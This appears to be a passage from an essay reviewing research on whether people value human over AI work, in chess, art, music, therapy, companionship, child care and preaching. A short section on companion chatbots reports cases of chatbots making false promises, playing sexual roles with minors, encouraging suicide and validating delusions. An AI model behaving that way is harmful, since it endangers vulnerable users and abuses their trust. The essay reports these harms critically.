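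Engines have made some human jobs more useful. Few viewers can tell who is winning a grandmaster game, but an engine can show them immediately, often while the players are still unsure. The broadcast from Geneva has three grandmasters as commentators alongside AI features that predict moves and estimate each side's chances, according to ChessBase's *World-сlass commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). The engine shows who is winning, and the commentators explain why a person might miss the right move.

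Other chess work has disappeared or now faces competition from computers. Long games used to stop overnight, and leading players had assistants who analyzed the position until morning. Organizers stopped adjourning games as computers became able to do the analysis. ChessBase now sells its Fritz program as a "personal chess coach". A pupil who mainly wants to know where she went wrong can get a better answer from an engine than from any human coach, though she may still want a coach to explain it or make her practice.

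### Go, and work that people need done

Professional Go also continued after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but Lee retired three years later. He told the New York Times in 2024 that after losing to AI he "could no longer enjoy the game". Kasparov, by contrast, played professionally for eight more years after losing to Deep Blue. Even when audiences still want human players, a particular player may no longer want to compete.

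Chess also differs from most work in that nobody needs the moves. A spectator who watches Gukesh instead of Stockfish sees weaker chess but is no worse off, and the mistakes may even make the game more exciting. A patient who chose a less accurate surgeon out of admiration for human skill could die as a result. The preference for human players is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which the customer needs the best result. It is better evidence about other sports and performances where the effort is part of what people come to see, although most people spend only a small share of their income on performers.

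## Paintings and live music

Chess spectators watch the players at work, but most people who own a painting never saw anyone paint it, and someone listening to a recorded song has usually never met the singer. They can enjoy the work without thinking about who made it. If they value it less after learning that a machine made it, they must care about the maker for some reason other than the excitement of a contest.

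### Judging without a label

When nobody tells people who made a work, they are poor at guessing, and they often prefer the machine's.

The online test of 50 pictures that Chen and colleagues analyzed first appeared on a blog in late 2024. It mixed 24 well-regarded pictures by human artists, some more than 500 years old, with 26 AI-generated pictures submitted by people who make AI art. The median score among 11,123 people at telling the two apart was 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The two pictures most often named as favorites were both AI-generated. Even among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favorite, compared with the 52% expected if they had picked at random. The test somewhat favored AI, because people with an eye for pictures had chosen which AI images to submit.

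The results for poems and songs are similar. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. The five AI poems got higher ratings. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance music in which listeners thought the AI songs were better than the human ones.

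Professional training didn't reverse the result in the computer-game market that Conlon and Schwardmann set up. They recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators, who designed games with the help of an AI coding agent. Buyers rated the games an AI had designed alone as more fun, more polished and more creative than the professionals' games, even though the AI had only one attempt at each game and couldn't test it. The professionals had expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's, but changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea.

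None of this shows that AI is better than the best living poet or songwriter. The judges were mostly members of the public, and the works were short. Experts might have preferred the human poems, which were by famous poets, though most people who buy books and music aren't experts.

### What a label changes

Label experiments usually find that people rate the same work lower when they believe AI made it. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij, combines the results for visual art and sorts them into three groups:

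| What people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic visual qualities, such as color | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Feelings, such as beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning, such as profundity and skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

Psychologists usually call an effect small if it is about a fifth of a standard deviation and moderate if it is about half of one. If a human label raised ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 58% of the human-labeled ratings would be above the AI-labeled average, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

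The results varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art. The bias was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online (Dolan, 2026, *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*). Many of the experiments described the AI as an artist working alone, which is rarely how artists use it. De Rooij compares the reaction to nineteenth-century anxiety about photography, which later became an established art. The age difference fits that comparison, though it could also mean that people care more about the maker as they get older.

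*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* provides the largest body of evidence on writing, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. People gave creative writing lower ratings when they believed that an AI had written it or had helped a human to write it. The penalty was small, averaging 6.2% according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*, but it persisted across different kinds of writing and despite several attempts to remove it. The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024 (University of Michigan, *Lit bots beware*), when readers were still getting used to chatbots.

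False labels also bias people's judgments. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment that used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in many different styles, and imitations by the AI model GPT-4. Some of the 556 participants saw the passages without labels, some with true labels and some with the labels swapped. Participants favored passages labeled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points. Thirteen AI models judged the same passages and favored those with the human label by 34.3 points.

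Ratings are free to give, and the evidence on spending is more mixed. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that listeners were less willing to pay for an AI song, and less keen to hear it again, once they knew its origin. But the effect appeared mainly among pop listeners, and in another experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label didn't lower ratings. Perhaps dance music fans already expect machines to make much of it, while pop fans expect a singer who means the words. In the game market, knowing who had designed a game made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, quotes Martin Abel and Reed Johnson, who concluded from their own research that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

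The way researchers present the works may explain some of the disagreement. In research described by Columbia Business School, participants in one exercise valued AI-labeled art 62% less than human-labeled art. Yet a human label made art seem more creative and valuable only when AI-labeled art was beside it. A shopper comparing two labeled prints may pay more for the human one, while someone who sees only that print in a café may not value it more for its label. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues also suggest, in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, that this difference in study design may help explain the contradictory findings.

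### The auction of art prints

People may prefer human work for a reason that has little to do with beauty: they want things that others can't have, and they doubt that anything made by AI can be exclusive.

The economists Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász tested the first part of this idea with ordinary purchases. In their model, a person wants a good more when other people want it and can't get it. Imas reports that participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random subset of people would have no chance to get it. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't be showing off, and because the exclusion was random, it gave them no information about quality. Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas worked, gives a more cautious figure of 50% or more. The effect also appeared in auctions, where randomly barring some people from bidding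 substantially raised the bids of those who remained, according to *Superiority-seeking and the preference for exclusion*.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then applied the idea to AI. People bid for physical art prints whose descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed and in whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44%, but of AI-generated work by only 21%. Imas explains that AI involvement made the work feel inherently reproducible, however many copies the description said existed.

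The 44% is the gain from exclusivity for human prints, not the price difference between human and AI prints. Suppose a human print and an AI print would each sell for $100 as one of many copies. If each were the only copy, the human print would sell for $144 and the AI print for $121, so the human print would be worth 19% more. If the AI print started at a lower price, the gap would be wider.

Reproducibility is a slightly odd explanation, since a print is already a reproduction and the human artist could make another. Bidders may have been thinking that anyone could ask an AI for a nearly identical picture. But Imas and Madarász's own model suggests another explanation. If owning the only copy is valuable because other people want it, and bidders think other people don't much want AI art, exclusivity will add less to an AI print even if everyone believes no second copy will ever exist. Asking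 bidders how much they thought others wanted each print would help distinguish these explanations.

On either reading, exclusivity should also raise the value of a machine-made object that people believe is unique and that many others want, so the preference isn't strictly for human work.

### Why people care about the maker

Scarcity also can't be the whole explanation. AI labels lower ratings of stories and of some songs, even though a digital story or song is equally easy to copy whether a person or a program made it.

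People may be paying for effort. A matchstick model of a cathedral is impressive because somebody spent four years gluing it together, and an identical model from a 3D printer isn't. Buyers in the game experiment showed no preference for human designers, even though many had just designed games themselves and knew how much work it took. But the work took little effort, since the coding agent wrote the programs and amateur designers typed an average of only 60 words of instructions per game. The result could be different if the human maker had worked for months.

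Others say that art is self-expression, and that an AI picture is worth less because nobody is expressing anything. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* describes an experiment that compared images made with personalized AI and standard AI. People gave the human user more credit for the personalized images and were more willing to call the user the author. They didn't find those images more beautiful, and they were no more willing to call them true art. But personalizing a program may be too weak a form of expression to test the idea properly.

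An AI label can also make people pay less attention to a work, which may be why some enjoy it less. In *Where does the bias begin?*, viewers who had no hints about a picture's meaning gave an average liking score of 4.77 to AI-labeled works and 5.17 to human-labeled ones. The gap was smaller when viewers received hints. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes two studies in which 399 people listened to instrumental clips and reported whether they imagined a story. They engaged less deeply with clips labeled as AI, even when humans had composed the music.

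Authenticity, the sense that a work really comes from its apparent creator, has more support. In the 16 writing experiments, ratings of authenticity statistically accounted for the AI penalty. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because readers who dislike a story for another reason may also call it inauthentic. De Rooij's meta-analysis also offers some evidence for authenticity, since the AI label lowered judgments of meaning and skill the most. Fame doesn't seem to protect an artist. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* reports that even the film composer Hans Zimmer's reputation suffered when participants believed he had used AI, although they assumed he had relied on it less than other composers would.

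But authenticity often means a connection with one particular person. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek gives the example of a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though the forgery was visually perfect. Ozimek takes this as evidence of how much people will pay for the human touch. The forger was presumably human too, however, so the owner had lost only the connection with Picasso. A market that values this connection can support Picasso without supporting painters in general.

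Finally, people may be objecting to the AI industry. When Christie's auctioned AI art in early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested that companies had trained the models on copyrighted pictures without permission, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. If this hostility explained everything, an AI label should lower a work's ratings compared with no label, and a human label should have no effect. But in Yunhao Zhang's research, described by MIT Sloan, people who knew the source favored human work and showed no aversion to AI work. In the Columbia study, however, the human label helped only when the work appeared beside AI-labeled art.

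Neither study separates dislike of AI companies from indifference to anything a machine makes. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same picture, telling some people that it came from a model trained with artists' consent and others that it came from a model trained without it. If only the people told there was no consent gave lower ratings, companies could remove much of the objection by paying artists.

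Some people seem to be defending the idea that creativity belongs to humans. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, in which an AI label made the same artwork seem less creative and so inspired less awe. The effect was strongest among people who considered creativity uniquely human, as Chen and colleagues note. The AI models' bias in the Queneau experiment suggests that such attitudes are partly learned, so people can presumably learn different ones. Fear for their careers can't explain the models' bias, and *The human-authorship halo* suggests that they absorbed it from human culture during training.

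### AI art on the market

An AI-generated song entered the German charts for the first time on August 1, 2024, according to Friedrichsen and colleagues. AI music can evidently find a large audience, but a chart position doesn't show how many listeners knew the song was AI-generated, or whether novelty was part of its appeal.

AI music can lower musicians' incomes even if no AI song becomes a hit. The streaming service Deezer receives about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly 44% of all new uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide. Most may have hardly any listeners, but streaming services divide royalties by share of streams, so a million songs played once each earn as much in total as one song played a million times. Friedrichsen and colleagues put streaming revenue in 2024 at $20.4 billion, of which 70% went to artists and their labels. If AI tracks got 5% of the streams,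 they would take about $714 million a year of that 70%.

The Christie's auction shows that some collectors will pay for art they know involved AI. It raised $728,784, and *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that the most expensive work sold for $277,200. That work was by Refik Anadol, who has an international reputation, and other artists in the sale had also exhibited at prestigious venues. Because collectors were buying from known people who use AI, the sale provides little evidence about whether they would buy art made without a human artist.

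Ordinary buyers of images may care less about the maker. Someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure has little reason to ask whose vision it expresses. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam studied an online marketplace for creative goods. Goldberg told Stanford GSB that the results suggest AI output is a substitute for human work. He and Lam don't support a ban, because they also saw enough benefit to consumers.

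Other businesses have found that their customers do object. The publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that AI had helped write it. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that McDonald's in the Netherlands pulled an AI-made Christmas advertisement after complaints, that Pinterest now lets users filter out AI images, and that some clothing and cookware brands advertise their content as human-made. These companies think the preference is worth money, but they may be reacting to a small number of angry customers, so their decisions are weaker evidence of what customers want than sales figures are.

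Human-authorship labels that buyers trust let them act on a preference for human work. In 2025 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. The mark depends largely on the author's word, and authors who used AI have a reason to hide it, since readers penalize even partial help. Honest authors also suffer without a reliable label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that on Amazon, where readers can't verify who wrote a book, any title can be suspected of being AI-generated. A seller could test the mark by offering the same book with and without it and comparing sales. If the mark made no difference, the preference found in label experiments would be of little use to writers.

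### The player piano and the phonograph

Live musicians don't need a certificate to prove that a human is performing, because the audience can see them. They have also competed with machines for more than a century, so their history is the longest test of whether people will keep paying for human performers.

Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. Holes in a roll of paper controlled the air pressure that pushed down the keys, and a person only had to pump the pedals. EIG points out that hotels, bars and restaurants still hire pianists for background music, while hardly anyone uses a player piano. Ozimek concludes that listeners prefer a person at the keyboard.

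Recorded music was a more serious competitor. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and recordings became steadily cheaper and more convenient. Cinemas had employed musicians to accompany silent films, but in 1927 *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronized recorded music to a full-length film. Musicians founded the Music Defense League and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music", but they lost all their cinema work. Filmgoers had come for the film, and most were evidently content with recorded music.

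Live music survived elsewhere. Ozimek notes that bars still pay bad bands to play, although anyone there could listen to Johnny Cash's *At Folsom Prison* for almost nothing. Over 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

This history is less reassuring about AI than it first appears, because a recording of Johnny Cash is still a human performance. The phonograph let one singer replace thousands of others, so the demand that survived in bars was for musicians in the room, and people who listen at home never had that demand. The player piano is a closer comparison to AI, but it was losing to the phonograph and radio as well as to live pianists.

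A reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that the US population has more than quadrupled since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only by a factor of about two and a half. Musicians' share of the population has therefore fallen by almost half, even though people can now hear far more music.

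## Comfort, therapy, child care and ministry

People who rate AI art lower usually do so only slightly. Americans object much more strongly to AI in a few other jobs, and imagining a better machine doesn't change their minds. Several of these jobs consist of caring for people who are young, unhappy or bereaved.

### The jobs Americans would keep human

In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School reported a survey of 2,357 US adults that covered 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, respondents rated each occupation they were given twice, first for AI with its current abilities and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and cost less. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

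The same people rated the same jobs both times, so the increase of 28 percentage points, or about 263 occupations, shows how much of the resistance depended on performance and price. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is of this kind. Their figures also allow a more cautious reading. People withheld support from 70% of occupations at first and still withheld it from 42% when the AI was better and cheaper, so the imagined improvement won them over in only two-fifths of the jobs they had wanted to protect. (Support may also have risen in other jobs without rising far enough to count.)

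To find out how much of the remaining resistance was a matter of principle, Friis and Riley measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. About 12% of occupations were off-limits to AI for this reason. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the highest and lowest scores on the seven-point scale. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation. With so few raters per occupation, chance could explain the order of the top three, but not the gap between clergy and file clerks.

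That leaves roughly 30% of occupations that people neither wanted to automate nor considered sacrosanct. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) lists nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers among the jobs people were ambivalent about. Some of this ambivalence may still reflect doubt about AI's performance. Respondents were told to assume that AI outperforms people, but those who can't quite believe in a faultless AI may still object to one in a reactor's control room.

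Other research also finds a small group of objections that don't depend on results. According to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most people don't oppose using AI, but most of those who do say they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Developers can reduce risks and stop a chatbot from pretending to be a person, but it's hard to see how they could make a robot priest seem less unnatural.

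The Friis–Riley survey asked what people would support for society, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Many Americans evidently use AI for part of a therapist's work, even though the public finds the idea of automating therapists repugnant. These findings are compatible because someone who uses a chatbot when no therapist is available hasn't replaced a therapist. SUFE reports that about 94% of respondents favored using present-day AI to help human workers. Riley warns that people may feel less comfortable about automation once it happens.

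### Identical replies with different labels

Therapists, nurses and priests all comfort people as part of their work. Psychologists have used label experiments to test whether that comfort depends on its source.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their own lives, then gave them a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The label saying who wrote the reply was sometimes false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but replies from either source did worse when people thought an AI had written them. When all the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and AI, so the two effects were about the same size.

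*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply. Participants shared a recent emotional experience, then read a response they were told came from either an AI or another participant. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. In the first study, the difference in rated empathy was 0.34 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people who thought a human had replied gave a higher rating than the average person who thought an AI had.

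Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with 272 people and a newer AI model. The label lowered ratings of the replies by 0.47 standard deviations, somewhat more than in the original study, but both groups still rated them above 8 out of 10 on average.

A label that mentions both a human and an AI may be no better than one that mentions only the AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when they thought a human had written it than when they thought an AI had. They rated advice they thought came from a human with AI assistance as low as advice they thought came from an AI alone. Mentioning AI also lowered ratings of reliability by a similar amount, so some people probably worried about mistakes as well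 as the lack of a human touch.

### Unlabeled replies from professionals

When people don't know whether a reply to someone's experience came from an AI or a human, they usually prefer the AI's, even if the human has relevant training. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed people descriptions of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human and one AI reply. In their third experiment, with 247 participants, the human replies came from trained crisis-line volunteers. Without labels, participants rated the AI 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale and preferred its reply 74% of the time. With accurate labels, its lead shrank to 0.38 points and participants preferred its reply 62% of the time.

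An earlier study compared answers from an AI and from doctors to medical questions on an online forum where verified physicians answer the public. Health professionals who judged the answers without knowing their source preferred the AI's in 78.6% of 585 cases and also considered the AI more empathetic. The doctors' answers were much shorter, and the doctors may have been writing between appointments.

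*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Ong and colleagues in which all 19 effects favored AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. This advantage is larger than the label penalty in most of the studies above, which fits Ovsyannikova's finding that AI can stay ahead even when people know it is AI.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also offer an explanation for the AI's success. They sorted the content of sympathetic messages into ten tactics and compared 3,265 AI replies with 1,290 human ones. Most of the AI replies followed the same template, restating the problem and reassuring the person that the feeling is normal, then giving advice or information. For example, an AI might write, "You've been looking after your mother alone for months, and anyone would be exhausted. You could ask your brother to take a weekend."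 In the first of two studies, a basic version of this pattern fitted about 90% of AI replies and 61% of human ones. A fuller version fitted 83–90% of AI replies in one sample, but only 60–83% in a sample held out to test it.

People like the template, but in these studies they mostly rated one reply to one problem. A friend who followed it in response to every problem for a year would start to sound insincere. The AI replies also rarely included questions, which a therapist has to ask constantly. But the models were instructed to give a single short reply, so they may do better in a real conversation.

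The best human writers may be close to the AI's level too. Mark Thornton of Dartmouth College compares AI sympathy to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where individual errors cancel out and the average is more accurate than nearly every guess. On this view, a chatbot combines what millions of people have written to comfort each other and leaves out the clumsy parts. This would explain why it does better than most people, but the best guess in a crowd can still be more accurate than the average.

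### What people choose

Most of these experiments assigned people a source of comfort. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose the source, labeled it accurately, and asked them to rate what they received. In the first three studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

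| Study | Participants | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in rated empathy or quality (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Human replies selected for quality or written by crisis responders | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own lives | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In every study, people chose human replies more often but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was large in the first two studies, where undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, and small in the third, which used selected writers. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. For instance, if people in the fourth study took their worst troubles to a human, the human writers had the harder job.

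The preference for humans was also fairly weak. The 58% rate is not far from chance, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. Rubin and colleagues found people willing to give up more for a human's attention. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that many participants preferred to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI's immediately. Some were willing to wait just so that a human would read about their experience, even though they would get no reply, so a better chatbot couldn't give them what they wanted.

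### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists use "empathy" for several things. Cognitive empathy is working out what somebody feels. Affective or emotional empathy is feeling something similar, and motivational empathy is caring about the person and wanting to help. A doctor can recognize that a patient is frightened without feeling any fear, and a baby can cry because another baby is crying, without understanding why.

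People apparently accept that an AI can recognize their feelings, but not that it shares them or cares. In one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues had an AI write replies that each emphasized one kind of empathy. Participants rated replies that showed understanding almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written them. Replies that expressed shared feeling or concern seemed more empathic when participants believed a human had written them. Zhao's replication found the same pattern.

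One argument for preferring sympathy from a person is that it is valuable partly because the person offering it gives something up. A friend who spends an evening with someone after a funeral gives up that evening and lets herself be upset, which shows that the bereaved person matters to her, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing. The psychologist Desmond Ong adds that empathy between people builds a relationship, so that each can turn to the other later. Many people want to be needed as well as helped, and such a relationship lets them give comfort as well as receive it.

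The evidence on effort doesn't fully support this argument. Wenger and colleagues found that replies seemed more empathic when people thought more effort had gone into them, and in two of their four studies this effect was stronger for human replies. But participants in all four studies thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have been judging effort by the length and polish of the message, or answering as though the AI were a person. Either way, people don't automatically discount an AI's sympathy on the grounds that it took no effort.

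Shared experience is harder to imitate. A woman who has had a miscarriage can tell another that it happened to her too. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 68% of popular replies on Reddit mentioned something from the writer's own life, compared with none of the AI replies in their first study. An AI could claim to have had a miscarriage, but that would help the reader only until she found out it was false.

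*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) provides some evidence that labels are not important. In its first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice that was labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled. AI advice scored half a standard deviation higher than human advice on cognitive empathy and a third of a standard deviation higher on motivational empathy, with no clear difference on emotional empathy. The labels had no statistically reliable effect on any rating.

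Two features of the experiment may explain this. The raters were judging advice to somebody else rather than seeking comfort themselves, so they had less reason to care whether the author shared the feeling. Also, 288 of the original 931 participants couldn't recall what they had been told about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded these people, but such a high number suggests that the labels made little impression even on some of those who remained. Average ratings were slightly lower under the AI label, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

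### Comfort from a false belief

Every reply in the Rubin experiments came from an AI, including those that participants believed a human had written. Participants who believed this got extra comfort, even though no human had sympathized with them. A skeptic could conclude that comfort requires only the belief that a human is replying, and that an AI can provide all of it as long as the recipient doesn't find out.

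This is probably true of how people feel at the time. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) makes a similar point, that finding out who wrote a reply changes the user's picture of the source but not the reply itself. But people want more from sympathy than a good feeling. Suppose Omar's mother dies and his friend Claire sends him a letter that he keeps for years. Then he learns that Claire had asked a chatbot for something suitable and pasted in the result. The letter did comfort him, but he wanted Claire to have thought about him, and she hardly had. Few people in Omar's position would say in advance that they didn't mind being fooled.

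Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. A sugar pill can relieve pain, but a doctor who prescribes one as real medicine deceives the patient, and the relief may not justify the deception. Thornton argues that even clear benefits from AI empathy might likewise not justify adopting it. The comparison fits a chatbot that poses as a person better than one that discloses it is an AI, since Ovsyannikova's raters preferred replies labeled as AI to those of crisis responders.

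Deception also becomes harder to keep up as AI becomes more common. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic when they suspected an AI had helped with it. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that the sense of sincerity may begin to disappear if people assume that every message is AI-generated. In that case even a sincere letter from Claire would comfort Omar less, and she would do better to visit him.

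Omar's disappointment is about Claire in particular, just as the owner of the forged Picasso wanted a connection with Picasso. A letter from a stranger paid to write it might have meant no more to him than the chatbot's. All the human writers in the Wenger study were strangers to the participants, which may be why the preference for them was so weak. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that the results could differ when the recipient knows the writer. If the strongest demand is for sympathy from friends and family, that demand will persist however good machines become, but it will provide few paid jobs.

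### A listener who doesn't judge

For some people the absence of a human is an advantage. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more personal information to machines, perhaps because they didn't fear criticism. A man who is ashamed of his gambling may find it easier to tell a program than a counselor, and easier to tell a counselor than his wife. Such a person wants to be understood without another person knowing his secret, so a listener who shared his feelings might even put him off.

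It's unclear how common this is. In the Rubin experiments, people who chose an AI over waiting for a human mainly said they wanted a quick answer or were curious. Speed is an ordinary performance advantage, and curiosity wears off. But participants were describing experiences they were already willing to share with a stranger. People with something shameful to discuss may have picked a different story or not taken part.

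The advantage also depends on trust. A chatbot that keeps records for a company is less private than it feels, and a user who realizes this may become as guarded as he would be with a person.

### Trials of AI therapy

Ratings of a single message are weak evidence of whether anyone gets better, because a patient may enjoy talking to a therapist who doesn't help her or find a useful session unpleasant.

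In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a clinical trial comparing people who used a generative AI therapy chatbot with people on a waiting list. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, the results suggested that the chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The trial is evidence that the chatbot was better than waiting, which is the realistic alternative for many people, but not that it was as good as a human therapist.

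To find out whether a therapist's humanity matters to recovery, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to a human or an AI of similar skill and follow their symptoms for months. If both groups recovered equally well, it would not matter that the therapist was human, at least for patients who want only relief. If patients did worse with the AI despite equally good advice, the reason might be that people work harder at therapy when they would be embarrassed to disappoint somebody. It would be hard for a therapist to have that effect without also having some power to judge the patient.

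AI can also help human helpers. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomized trial in which an AI offered suggestions to people as they wrote replies to others in distress. Their replies became more empathic than those of a control group, especially among people who had struggled with empathy at first, and there was no sign that they became dependent on the tool. This looks like a good compromise, although the medical advice experiment suggests that patients who learn of the AI's help might rate the helper lower.

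### Companion chatbots

Some people use chatbots as friends or romantic partners rather than as therapists. Festor and colleagues cite a survey in which 52% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner.

The evidence on how AI companions affect their users is mixed. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite studies that link chatbots to less loneliness and, for some users, fewer suicidal thoughts. Zhao describes her earlier survey research, in which people who interacted with companions on Character.AI tended to have lower well-being. Users said the companions gave them emotional support, but time with a chatbot can also displace time with people. Because the research was a survey, it can't show whether the companions lowered well-being or whether unhappy people were more likely to turn to them.

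Some of the harms are severe. Festor and colleagues mention chatbots that have made false promises, played sexual roles with minors and encouraged suicide, and point out that developers design many AI tools to maximize engagement. The Association for Psychological Science describes cases in which chatbots validated delusions. The template is part of the danger, because telling people that their feelings are reasonable comforts most of them but can be disastrous for someone who believes his neighbors are poisoning him.

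These harms are mostly faults in a product, so they give little reason to think that companionship requires a human. A human friend who agreed with everything would also be bad for a deluded man, and developers could build a chatbot that disagrees when it should. Success would be hard to measure, because users may prefer the version that flatters them.

Even a well-designed companion could have drawbacks. Ong is concerned that people who take every problem to an AI won't develop the skills to cope by themselves. Loneliness pushes people to seek company, much as hunger pushes them to eat. A companion that relieved loneliness without leading to any human contact could leave a teenager content but isolated. Whether that would be bad for him depends partly on whether a life with good machine company and little human company is missing something, which no loneliness scale can measure. Some products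 are designed to avoid this problem. ElliQ, a social robot for older people, prompts its users to contact their families and friends.

### Child care

Child care is unusual because the parent chooses the carer but the child spends the day with them. Asking a four-year-old whether she would mind a machine carer wouldn't settle the matter, and her preferences are still forming. If she grew up with a robot, she might come to love it, and that might trouble her parents more than if she disliked it.

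Parents' objections could concern performance, since today's robots can't be trusted to lift a toddler out of a bath. Survey respondents were asked to imagine a better AI, to remove that concern, and childcare workers still had almost the highest repugnance score. People may believe that a child needs someone who loves her, or that she learns how to treat people by living among them. The second belief is partly a prediction about development, so long-term evidence could in principle disprove it. But few parents or ethics committees would agree to leave children largely in the care of machines for years to collect that evidence, so the objection may persist untested for a long time.

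### Robot preachers

Clergy had the highest repugnance score of all, but they do several kinds of work, including writing sermons, counseling the bereaved and performing rites. AI can already write a sermon. Counseling raises the same questions about comfort as therapy. Rules determine who can perform some rites. Only a priest can hear a Catholic's confession, so a machine that gave wiser advice than any priest still couldn't absolve anyone unless the Church changed its law.

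Preaching is the part of ministry that researchers have tested. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of worshippers at a Buddhist temple that had introduced a robot preacher, and a randomized experiment at a Taoist temple. In both places, people found the robot less credible than a human preacher, showed less religious commitment after hearing it, and thought less of the temple for using it. An online experiment had a similar result, partly explained by participants' belief that the preacher had no mind.

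In experiments on comfort, people often liked the AI's words more than a human's. Preaching differs because a preacher asks listeners to believe something and live by it. A preacher who has given up money or marriage for the faith gives them some reason to think he means what he says. A robot has nothing to give up, so a listener could admire every sentence of its sermon and still not be persuaded.

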